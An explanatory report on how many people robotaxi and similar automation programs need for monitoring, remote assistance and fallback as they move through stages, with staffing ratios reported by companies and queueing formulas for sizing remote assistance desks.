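# Staffing Human Oversight While AI Systems Move from Supervised to Autonomous Operation

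## What work is left for people when a system is handed over in stages?

Phased handover means moving a task from people to an automated system in stages, each with less human supervision than the last. Robotaxi companies do this when they bring driverless cars to a city. Airlines did something similar over several decades as flight computers took on more of the flying, and social media platforms have done it with reviewing posts. People who once did the task now oversee the system that does it. They watch it, answer its requests, deal with accidents and take over when it fails. An operator has to recruit, train and pay these people, and cannot assume that their number will shrink in step with each improvement in the automation.

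### The stages of a robotaxi program

When a company brings robotaxis (taxis driven by an automated system) to a new city, it usually starts with people driving. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, was about to map a German city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In the next stage, the system drives while a safety driver sits at the wheel, watches, and can take control at any moment. Waymo had reached this stage in Charlotte, North Carolina, by July 2026. It planned to offer autonomous rides to its employees next, and then to the public, according to WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026).

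Some companies add a stage in which the person moves to another seat and, as a safety monitor, watches the same road with fewer controls within reach. The news site techyes reported in 2026 that most vehicles in Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, still carried someone in the front passenger seat. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Tesla called the same service "fully autonomous", so a company's label doesn't reliably show whether a monitor is in the car.

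After that, the car runs empty, with remote support. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo would remove its in-car supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By late August, the company had final approval to start service in San Diego (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

The last stage is a large fleet with few staff per vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, excluding roadside crews and most other support staff. The fleet has since grown, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) puts it at 4,488 vehicles in November.

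Each stage applies to a particular place and type of road, so one company can be at several of these stages at once, as Waymo was in the summer of 2026. A company can also go backwards if a regulator withdraws permission. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", and the company linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

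### Monitoring, incident response and fallback

Continuous monitoring lasts the whole time the system is driving. The person has to notice an error without any alert and correct it before it does harm. In traffic, they may have only a second or two. A safety driver can do this for only one car at a time. People also get worse at it the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

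SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of this vocabulary, distinguishes monitoring from waiting for an alert, which it calls receptivity. For example, a person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. A receptive person can do other things while waiting, including helping another vehicle.

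Incident response relies on receptivity, because an event triggers it. Most events are small. A car sends a request, and a person checks whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty or suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds". The agent then returns to a general pool and waits for a request from any other car. The driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent answers. For collisions, Waymo keeps a separate Event Response Team of its most experienced agents, who talk to the police and the rider, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. One person can handle incidents for many vehicles, provided that the vehicles do not all need help at once.

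Human fallback begins when the automation cannot continue and a person has to perform the task. How fast that person must act depends on what the system can do alone in the meantime. A safety driver may have to grab the wheel at once. A driverless car can stop and wait, and Waymo tells its riders that a roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and get into the driver's seat. Roadside workers handle one vehicle at a time and have to travel to it, so a company needs them in every city it serves. Sometimes someone else reaches the car first. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer, who had other work to do, got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way during a shooting in Austin in March 2026.

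### Driving levels and the minimal risk condition

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by who performs which part of the driving. Three of these levels matter for staffing, and each sets a different deadline for the human to act.

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a driver supervises it and must take over immediately whenever necessary.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must stay ready to respond. After it issues a request to intervene, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds.
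- At Level 4 the system does all the driving and also handles its own failures, with no expectation that anyone will step in. It does so only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, hours and road types for which its makers built it.

A vehicle's automation level describes what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, not how many people supervise it today. SAE International states that a Level 4 system in a test car remains Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. That driver does the same work as a Level 2 driver. One Level 4 fleet can therefore have a person in every car while another has a few dozen people for thousands of cars.

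A Level 4 vehicle handles its own failures by reaching a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition permits a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel, not only on the shoulder. Waymo likewise tells riders that its cars will pull over "or, if necessary, stop in the road".

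Bryant Walker Smith, in *Comparing Robotaxis*, about rides he took in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025, complains that the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused". He writes that the model case was, from the beginning, a stop outside the active lanes. He would arguably classify a car that simply pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, as Level 3. Both kinds of stop may satisfy the definition, but an operator has time to send someone to a car on the shoulder. A car in a live lane needs a much quicker human response because it obstructs everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance, until a person or the system moves it.

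### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person sends information or advice while the vehicle's system keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Smith writes that when Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan need help, staff in a support center drive them remotely using vehicle-like controls.

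The difference matters for staffing because a remote driver handles one vehicle and needs a fast, unbroken connection for as long as it moves, while a remote assistant can answer late. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a missed request not affect safety. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a truck pulling safely off the freeway if nobody answers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote to Markey that its cars come to a controlled stop if the link drops during a session.

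Some companies have tools that let remote staff move a stopped or slow car. Tesla told Senator Markey that, as a last resort, its remote operators can take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

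By contrast, BSI (2023), the British national standards body, counts a person as driving remotely if they monitor the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", even if they never touch a control. BSI excludes any such intervention from remote assistance. This test is more useful for counting staff, because a person who must be ready to intervene at once gives the vehicle as much attention as a person steering it.

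In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo car might properly count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it is asking for help. Waymo replies to this kind of criticism that its agents never steer and that the system can reject their advice. Waymo has the better case under SAE's definitions, since the system keeps performing the driving task throughout. But the system has to recognize bad advice in order to reject it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The case shows that an assistant who never touches the controls can still cause a traffic violation, though one case can't show how often this happens.

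### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the work left to people is harder than it looks. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and based her argument on other researchers' studies rather than an experiment of her own. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over.

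Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practices. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use most often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this, and needs more skill than average because something unusual has usually gone wrong.

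A person monitoring a computer cannot verify each decision as it happens if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The monitor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, the monitor has "an impossible task".

She proposed that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Robotaxi and trucking companies still rely on skills from earlier manual work. Aurora has retrained commercially licensed drivers as remote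 assistance specialists, and Tesla looks for candidates with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience.

The argument fits a safety driver closely but a pooled remote assistant less well. Bainbridge acknowledged that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. An agent who answers requests from thousands of cars does too, even if each car rarely needs help. Serious emergencies are still rare for each agent, though, and the routine work can change quickly. Motional told Markey that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. This drop is consistent with automation removing the easy parts of a job first, but Motional did not say whether the remaining requests are harder.

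A more recent response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), disputes the remedies. It argues that training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in human performance as a fault to control, even though few of them would work without people who adapt. On that view, an operator that gives its remote staff overly rigid procedures risks losing the flexibility it kept them for.

### Cockpits and moderation queues

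Aviation and content moderation went through similar stages. Pilots flew by hand, then supervised an autopilot from the same seats. Uncrewed aircraft, whose pilots work from the ground, correspond to the empty car. On social media platforms, people once decided what to do with each post that users reported. Software then began to sort the reported posts, and later to remove posts by itself, which left people with appeals, doubtful cases and spot checks.

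The comparison fails first because a robotaxi in trouble can usually stop, while an aircraft in the air cannot. Bainbridge used the aircraft as her example of a process that someone or something must stabilize because nobody can shut it down. An aircraft can reach a minimal risk condition only by landing, so the human fallback must already be on board or connected by a working radio link. However, pilots at cruising altitude often have minutes to diagnose a fault, unlike a safety driver in city traffic.

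Moderation differs from both because most of its errors are partly reversible and most of its work can wait. A platform can restore a post that its software removed by mistake, and a moderator in another time zone can clear tonight's queue tomorrow. A harmful post keeps reaching people until someone takes it down, but a platform can still let a backlog build up on a busy day. A robotaxi operator can do that only while its stopped cars are not blocking anyone, and an airline cannot do it with an aircraft in flight.

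## At which stage is the most staff needed?

A robotaxi company needs the most staff per vehicle during an overlap stage, when it employs both safety drivers and remote desk staff. Its total staff can keep rising long after that, because a growing fleet may need more people even as each car needs fewer. The number needed at any one moment depends on how many cars need help at once.

### Staff per vehicle and total staff

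For each hour of service, one formula covers every stage:

staff-hours = vehicles in service × (share with a person aboard + remote work per vehicle + field work per vehicle)

The share with a person aboard is 1 when every car has a safety driver and 0 when none does. Remote work per vehicle is the number of remote staff on duty divided by the number of vehicles, so one operator for 20 cars gives 0.05. Field work covers staff who go to the cars or receive them at the depot, such as roadside crews, cleaners and mechanics. The sum in brackets is staff per vehicle.

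If the fleet doubles, total staff falls only if staff per vehicle drops by more than half. If the fleet triples, the drop has to exceed two-thirds. With a smaller drop, the company needs at least as many people as before, even if the driving system has improved.

The table works through four stages for an invented company. Every number in it is an assumption.

| Stage (all figures assumed) | Vehicles in service | Person aboard | Remote work | Field work | Staff per vehicle | Staff on duty |
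|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in every car | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 110 |
| Overlap of drivers and remote desk | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 270 |
| First driverless service | 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 175 |
| Large fleet | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 375 |

Staff per vehicle peaks at 1.35 in the overlap stage and then falls by about 90%. Total staff drops from 270 to 175 when most of the drivers leave, but rises above 270 again once the large fleet exceeds 2,160 cars. A manager might mistake the initial drop for the start of a lasting decline. In the last row of the table, the 2% of cars that still have a person aboard represent testing in new cities, where the sequence starts again.

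The peak comes late only if the fleet keeps growing. If the company stopped at 1,000 cars with the same 0.125 staff per vehicle, it would have only 125 people on duty, and its total would have peaked in the overlap stage. If it grew from 3,000 cars to 9,000, the total would shrink only if staffing fell below about 0.042 per vehicle.

Goldman Sachs Research expects the world's commercial robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to roughly six million in 2035, according to Wong's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. It also estimates that the number of vehicles per remote worker could rise from 6 to 26 over about the same period. Together, these figures imply roughly 1,200 remote workers in 2025 and 230,000 by about 2035. The workforce would grow about 200-fold even though the number of workers per vehicle fell by about three-quarters. Such forecasts can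 be badly wrong, but even a tenth of the expected fleet, at 26 vehicles per worker, would need about 20 times as many remote workers as in 2025.

### Why drivers and remote staff overlap

A company needs trained remote staff before its first car runs without a safety driver, and those staff need cars to practice on, so it has to employ both groups for a time. Wong interviewed two remote operators who joined the Chinese company Pony.ai in 2022, when many of its vehicles still had safety staff on board. In Wuhan, Baidu's Apollo Go employed some safety operators inside cars under test and others who monitored its in-service robotaxis remotely, according to Sixth Tone's *On the Go*.

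The Wuhan case also shows why the overlap can last. Baidu expanded its service area in 2023 and made Li Cheng, one of its first safety operators there, a "road tester". Li's new job was to track road surfaces, traffic lights, roadworks and detours in the added districts. Cars in the original zone could run without staff aboard, but cars in the new districts still needed someone in them, so Baidu kept paying for both kinds of work in one city.

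Training lengthens the overlap further. New remote operators at Pony.ai train for about a month and then typically work for about six months under one-on-one supervision by an experienced colleague, Wong reports. Motional's program takes about 60 days. A growing company therefore has to hire for a fleet it does not yet have. Pony.ai's fleet had reached 2,000 cars by mid-2026, and its chief executive, James Peng, expected 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). A trainee who started in June would start working alone around January, when the fleet was expected to be 75% larger.

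Some staff move from one stage to the next. Sun Jian, whom Wong also interviewed, left a job as a driving instructor to become a Pony.ai safety operator in 2021, and moved to remote assistance after the company received approval for driverless tests at the end of 2022. *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023), which draws on interviews with 13 industry experts, found that many of the field agents who drive to stranded robotaxis are also former safety drivers. These transfers reduce the need to recruit but do little to lower peak staffing, since nobody can work in a test car and at a remote desk during the same shift.

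Moving the safety operator to another seat doesn't reduce staffing either. Chinese companies moved their operators from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat and later to the back before taking them out of the car, and the share of cars with a person aboard stayed at 1 until that last step. Regulation can also keep the share at 1. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained safety staff to ride in autonomous passenger and freight vehicles, with an exception for driverless taxis that people monitor remotely. Under such a rule, a company running autonomous trucks or buses needs at least one person in each vehicle, however good the technology becomes.

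### How many people one seat takes

The figures so far count people on duty, but a company has to employ several people for every seat it fills day and night. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each, one seat takes at least 168/40 = 4.2 people. Holidays, sickness and training add to this, and so do breaks if a colleague has to cover them.

The shifts that companies described to Senator Markey in early 2026 imply staffing close to that minimum. Waymo listed three nine-hour shifts a day, each overlapping the next by an hour. Covering those 21 shifts a week takes 4.2 people working five shifts each. Tesla's remote operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat, so filling one seat around the clock would take about 4.5 people working five shifts a week. May Mobility, another driverless-car company, gives its agents 80 minutes of breaks per shift, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes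 of active work. At five shifts a week, a seat would take 4.9 people around the clock, although most of May Mobility's agents work only in the daytime. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week. They average 42 hours a week, so four people can fill a seat before accounting for breaks and leave, which is slightly fewer than at the other companies, but each person works much longer days.

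Some of this staffing does not depend on the size of the fleet. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston report that some cities require a robotaxi company to have a remote worker available to first responders at all times. Meeting that requirement takes at least 4.2 employees, whether the company has ten cars in the city or a thousand. A company can share these employees among several cities by answering calls from one center.

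Longer operating hours can also hide the staff reduction from removing drivers. Suppose the invented company runs its cars for 80 hours a week during the overlap stage. It then needs two employees for each position, or 540 to keep 270 people on duty. If it runs a driverless service around the clock in the next stage, it needs at least 735 employees to keep 175 people on duty. It therefore employs about a third more people, even though about a third fewer are on duty at a time. A real example of such hours is Pony.ai, whose technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said in its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that its driverless fleet operated around the clock in many cities.

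### Reported staffing ratios

Most published staffing ratios count only remote staff. The AV Market Strategist, an industry publication quoted by Human Progress, reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. It attributes the requirement to worries about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. It also reports that Pony.ai had one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025.

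In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. That same month, Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistance agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

| Company or rule | Date | Reported figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's earlier rule | Since loosened | About 1 to 3 | Remote operators required per vehicle | Human Progress |
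| Cruise | November 2023 | About 1.5 to 1 | Operations workers per vehicle; unclear whether on duty or employed | New York Times |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 1 to 15–20 | Remote assistance agents per driverless vehicle | CNBC |
| Pony.ai | First quarter of 2025 | 1 to 20 | Remote operators per vehicle; unclear whether on duty or employed | Human Progress |
| Pony.ai | Target for end of 2025 | 1 to 30 | As above | Human Progress |
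| Waymo | February 2026 | About 70 for over 3,000, or 1 to 43 | Remote agents on duty worldwide, per vehicle in the whole fleet | Waymo's letter to Markey |
| Goldman Sachs estimate | 2026 | 1 to 6 | Remote operations staff per vehicle; unclear whether on duty or employed | Wong |

In the model's terms, remote work per vehicle is 0.33 under China's rule, 0.05 at Pony.ai and 0.023 at Waymo. These figures are consistent with a decline as companies mature, but they come from different companies, which may count differently. Nobody has published figures for one company from its first safety drivers to a large fleet.

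Under the Chinese rule, which fixes one term of the formula, a fleet the size of Waymo's in February would have needed 1,000 remote operators on duty and at least 4,200 employees to cover the shifts. The number of operators would also have grown in proportion to the fleet, so better software could not have slowed the hiring.

One of Cruise's two figures is more than 20 times the other, mainly because it covers many kinds of operations staff and the other covers only remote agents. If the 1.5 workers per vehicle were employees on round-the-clock rotas, about 0.36 per vehicle would have been on duty at a time, close to the 0.35 assumed above for a first driverless service. If all 1.5 were on duty at once, Cruise had more staff per driverless car than the invented company has per car with a driver.

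A similar ambiguity may explain why Goldman's ratio looks so much worse than Waymo's. Waymo's 70 agents on duty imply at least 294 employed, or about 10 vehicles per employee. That is much closer to Goldman's 6 than Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent on duty is.

The vehicle count can also mislead, because cars that are charging or parked seldom need help. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million autonomous miles a week in February. If we assume they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent on duty. Waymo's totals work out to about 340 miles or 34 paid trips per agent-hour. Miles and trips per agent-hour would compare companies more fairly than cars per agent, since one company may keep its cars much busier than another.

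Newer figures for the Chinese companies are less precise. In March 2026 Lou credited Pony.ai's safety record with improving the efficiency of its remote assistants, and on the later call he said the vehicle-to-staff ratio for remote and ground teams had "improved significantly". He gave no number either time, so his statements do not show whether the company reached its target of 1 to 30. WeRide had about 1,000 cars in China at the end of April, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026), but calculating a ratio also requires a staff count. Caixin lists Apollo Go's fleet size as undisclosed.

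### Waymo's undisclosed request rate

The AV Market Strategist treats the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The ratio rules out having one person watch each car, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. If a request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents with no idle time could answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate may be far lower, but the headcount alone cannot establish that.

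When Markey asked for the rate, Waymo replied that improvements to its driving system had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. It withheld the rate as a trade secret, saying that disclosure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the raw number is not material, because the driving system resolves most requests before an agent answers. May Mobility withheld its own rate partly because companies do not measure requests in a standard way, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

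The direction of Waymo's claim is credible, since the company tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Pony.ai's operators describe a similar change. One told Wong that robotaxis used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but now usually drive around it.

Total staff depends on how far work per mile falls. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026, to 4,488 vehicles. If each car drives as far as before, work per mile would have to fall by about a third to keep the desk at 70 agents. "Materially reduced" could mean a fall of a tenth or of nine-tenths. Waymo says staffing levels will "change accordingly", which could mean up or down. Waymo could show which by publishing a second dated headcount, without disclosing the request rate.

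Remote operators handle problems with riders as well as requests from the driving system. Wong describes a Pony.ai operator who now spends much of the day dealing with riders who have not buckled up, have left a door ajar or are touching the safety equipment. Concerts in Guangzhou brought many first-time riders over four nights in 2026, and they pressed the customer service button to ask where to put luggage or whether they could change their destination. The number of such calls depends on how many riders there are and how familiar they are with the service. It may fall as people get used to driverless cars, but a better driving system does not prevent these calls.

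### Jobs outside the ratios

Waymo told Markey that its remote agents are a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet. It also listed mechanics, charging electricians, depot builders, security guards, facilities managers, "service specialists" who prepare cars for passengers, and professional drivers who validate the technology. The builders leave when the depots are finished, but most of the others stay for as long as the cars run. Waymo said there are "hundreds" of these jobs in the cities it serves but gave no total, so nobody outside the company can calculate the field term of the formula.

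Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston studied what happens to a taxi driver's tasks in a robotaxi service. They took 11 rides in a public robotaxi service in the summer of 2022, interviewed experts who covered six companies, and compared the results with two earlier ethnographies of taxi and ride-hailing work. A taxi driver drives, cleans and refuels the car, answers questions, takes payment and deals with accidents. In a robotaxi service, software handles the driving and payment. A remote assistant answers riders and helps the car, a field agent goes to incidents, and a service technician cleans and charges the car. The technician also has tasks that taxi drivers don't have, such as starting up the software and downloading the car's data.

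The same three researchers, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, later studied these jobs as a connected system in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026). Using government occupation data, observations, interviews and documents, they identified three patterns in how roles change, which they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The division of the driver's job among technicians, field agents and remote assistants seems a clear case of distributing, and the remote assistant's mix of customer service and technical help looks like consolidating. They mainly criticize earlier research for examining only part of the work, such as driving, and so missing changes elsewhere in the system. A staffing ratio for the remote desk misses those changes too.

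Field work per vehicle may also fall, though for different reasons than remote work. Lou told investors that Pony.ai's cars can share ordinary parking lots and drive themselves to an open charger, so a small ground team can serve a large fleet. But each new city needs its own roadside crew, even if existing crews elsewhere have time to spare. Kaplan and colleagues note that companies must balance labor costs against response times.

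Once each remote operator covers many vehicles, these local jobs account for most of a company's remaining staff. Going from 3 vehicles per remote operator to 20 reduces the remote staff on duty by 0.28 of a person per vehicle, while going from 20 to 43 reduces it by less than 0.03. With one field worker for every 20 cars, Waymo would have about twice as many field workers as remote agents.

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) is consistent with this arithmetic. It compares cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service, based on observations of working services, 27 interviews and archival documents. Robotaxi costs were highly sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number was low, and companies reached economies of scale relatively quickly. Labor remained a significant cost,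 although robotaxis were still cheaper to operate than taxis. How busy the cars were and how far they drove in a year affected costs most.

In their model, frontline jobs would fall by between 57% and 76% if work moved from taxis to robotaxis, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. The estimate assumes that robotaxis replace existing taxi work. It compares the two services side by side, so it does not capture any temporary peak in staffing while drivers and remote staff overlap. Total employment could still recover if cheaper rides attract more passengers. However, if robotaxi staffing per unit of service stayed constant, the industry would need to grow to between 2.3 and 4.2 times the size of the taxi business it replaced to employ as many frontline workers.

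## How many remote operators does a fleet need on a normal day?

A remote assistance desk works like a call center. Cars send requests for help at unpredictable times, any free operator answers, and requests wait when every operator is busy. Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics for this about a century ago. The two main inputs are how often requests arrive and how long each one takes. Waymo and May Mobility withhold their request rates, so this example uses assumed figures.

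### Offered load

Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles in service. Each one sends a help request once every two hours on average, and an operator spends 30 seconds on each.

- The request rate, λ (lambda), is 3,000 / 2 = 1,500 requests an hour.
- The average handling time, h, is 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour.
- The offered load, a, is λ × h = 1,500 / 120 = 12.5.

The offered load is the average number of operators who are busy at once. In this example, the requests create 750 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 12.5 operators constantly busy.

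That number is a minimum. Twelve operators would fall further behind all day. Thirteen could keep up on average, but most requests would still wait, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. The desk receives 25 requests in an average minute, but it might receive 15 in one minute and 35 in another. Operators who are idle in the quiet minute cannot use that time to handle requests that arrive in the busy one.

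### The chance of waiting

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for this in 1917, now known as Erlang C. Let c be the number of operators on duty and P the chance that a new request finds all of them busy. Then, as long as c is larger than a:

P = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + T), where T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The terms in the sum are the relative likelihoods of having 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to c − 1, requests in progress. T is the relative likelihood that every operator is busy, however long the queue. P is therefore T's share of the total. The average wait, including requests that do not wait, is P × h/(c − a).

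The formula describes what van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, call the most basic queue with several servers. Requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, handling times vary at random around their mean, and operators take requests in order of arrival. For the fleet of 3,000, it gives these results:

| Operators on duty | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
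|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96% | 85% | 51 seconds |
| 15 | 83% | 40% | 5 seconds |
| 16 | 78% | 26% | 2 seconds |
| 18 | 69% | 10% | 0.6 seconds |
| 20 | 63% | 3.5% | 0.1 seconds |
| 22 | 57% | 1% | Under 0.1 seconds |

The first few spare operators shorten the wait the most. Going from 13 to 16 cuts the average wait from almost a minute to about two seconds, while going from 20 to 22 saves a small fraction of a second. With 20 on duty, about 53 of the 1,500 requests each hour would have to wait, for four seconds on average. The operators would be idle more than a third of the time, but reducing that idle time would lengthen the queue.

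The right number depends on how much harm a wait does. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) reports that a typical call center aims to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Fifteen operators would answer about 92% of this fleet's requests in that time. That may be good enough for a car on the shoulder, but a car blocking a live lane needs an answer sooner. The examples that follow use a stricter target, under which at most 5% of requests wait at all. To meet it, this fleet needs 20 operators on duty, or at least 84 employees if the desk stays open around the clock.

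### Square-root staffing

A shorter rule gives nearly the same answer without the factorials:

c ≈ a + β√a

If there were always enough operators, the number of requests in progress would average a and typically vary by about √a in either direction. The company therefore staffs for the average plus a cushion of β√a operators. With a larger β, fewer requests wait, but operators are idle more often.

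For large desks, the chance of waiting depends almost entirely on β. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give it as 1/(1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)), where φ(β) is the height of the standard bell curve at β and Φ(β) is the area under the curve to the left of β. With β = 1, about 22% of requests wait, and with β = 2, just under 3% do. For the fleet of 3,000, β = 2 gives 12.5 + 2 × 3.54 = 19.6, or 20 operators after rounding up.

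The cushion grows with the square root of the load, so it shrinks relative to the load as the fleet grows. If the fleet quadruples to 12,000 vehicles, the load quadruples to 50, but the cushion only doubles, from about 7 operators to about 14. The desk then needs 64 people, not the 80 it would need if staffing also quadrupled. *Economies of Scale*, a summary table on a Technion website, compares this approach with two others. A company that kept the cushion at 7 as its fleet grew would eventually make almost every request wait. One that increased the cushion in proportion to the fleet would eventually have almost no waiting, but would pay for many more idle operators.

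| Vehicles | Handling time | Offered load | Rule with β = 2 | Operators needed (at most 5% wait) | Vehicles per operator on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 seconds | 0.42 | 1.7 | 3 | 33 |
| 3,000 | 15 seconds | 6.25 | 11.3 | 12 | 250 |
| 3,000 | 30 seconds | 12.5 | 19.6 | 20 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 60 seconds | 25 | 35 | 35 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 5 minutes | 125 | 147.4 | 146 | 21 |
| 12,000 | 30 seconds | 50 | 64.1 | 64 | 188 |

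The fleet of 100 shows the opposite effect. Its cars generate less than half of one person's work, but 42% of requests would wait with one operator, and about 7% would with two. Meeting the target takes three operators, who would be idle 86% of the time. Thirty companies with 100 cars each would need 90 operators in total, while one company with 3,000 equally good cars would need 20. A low number of vehicles per operator may therefore mean only that a company is small or runs a separate desk in each city.

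Handling time matters as much as the request rate, because the load is the product of the two. If each request took five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the same fleet would need 146 operators. Doubling either the number of requests, as on a busy evening, or the time each one takes would raise the requirement from 20 to 35. If software halves the number of requests by eliminating the easy ones, but the rest take twice as long on average, the company needs as many operators as before.

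Waymo's roughly 70 agents for 3,000 cars would fit an offered load of about 55 under the rule with β = 2, or 66 seconds of work per vehicle-hour, compared with 15 seconds in the example. Waymo may instead have less work and keep more spare agents than the rule calls for.

### Requests that arrive in batches

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) showed that support desks need a much larger margin of spare staff when many requests arrive at the same instant. The published paper applies this to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City, but a 2020 version dealt with remote support for driverless cars.

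The batches in that earlier version come from a proposed method called look-ahead assistance. When a car approaches a situation it may not be able to handle, software simulates several ways the next moments could unfold. It sends these scenes at once to different remote operators, who each decide what the car should do. If one of the scenes happens, the car already has instructions. One difficult moment therefore creates a batch of jobs. Larger batches are safer because they cover more possible futures and let several people judge the same scene.

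For batches of a fixed size n, the researchers' approximation leads to a modified square-root rule:

c ≈ a + β√(a(n + 1)/2)

When n = 1, this is the ordinary rule. Suppose the fleet of 3,000 produces the same 1,500 jobs an hour, but in batches of nine. The load is still 12.5, but the cushion more than doubles, so the desk needs about 29 operators instead of 20. They would be busy only 43% of the time, and some jobs would still wait. Daw and colleagues offered this kind of approximation as a guide to intuition and used a more exact method for their own estimates.

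The main result is for large n. If the number of difficult moments per hour stays the same but each one creates twice as many jobs, the desk needs twice as many operators. Pooling does not reduce that number, because all the jobs in a batch arrive together. If the number of difficult moments per hour doubles instead, the desk needs fewer than twice as many operators, as in the ordinary rule. A manager who counted only jobs per hour would treat the two cases as equal and understaff the first.

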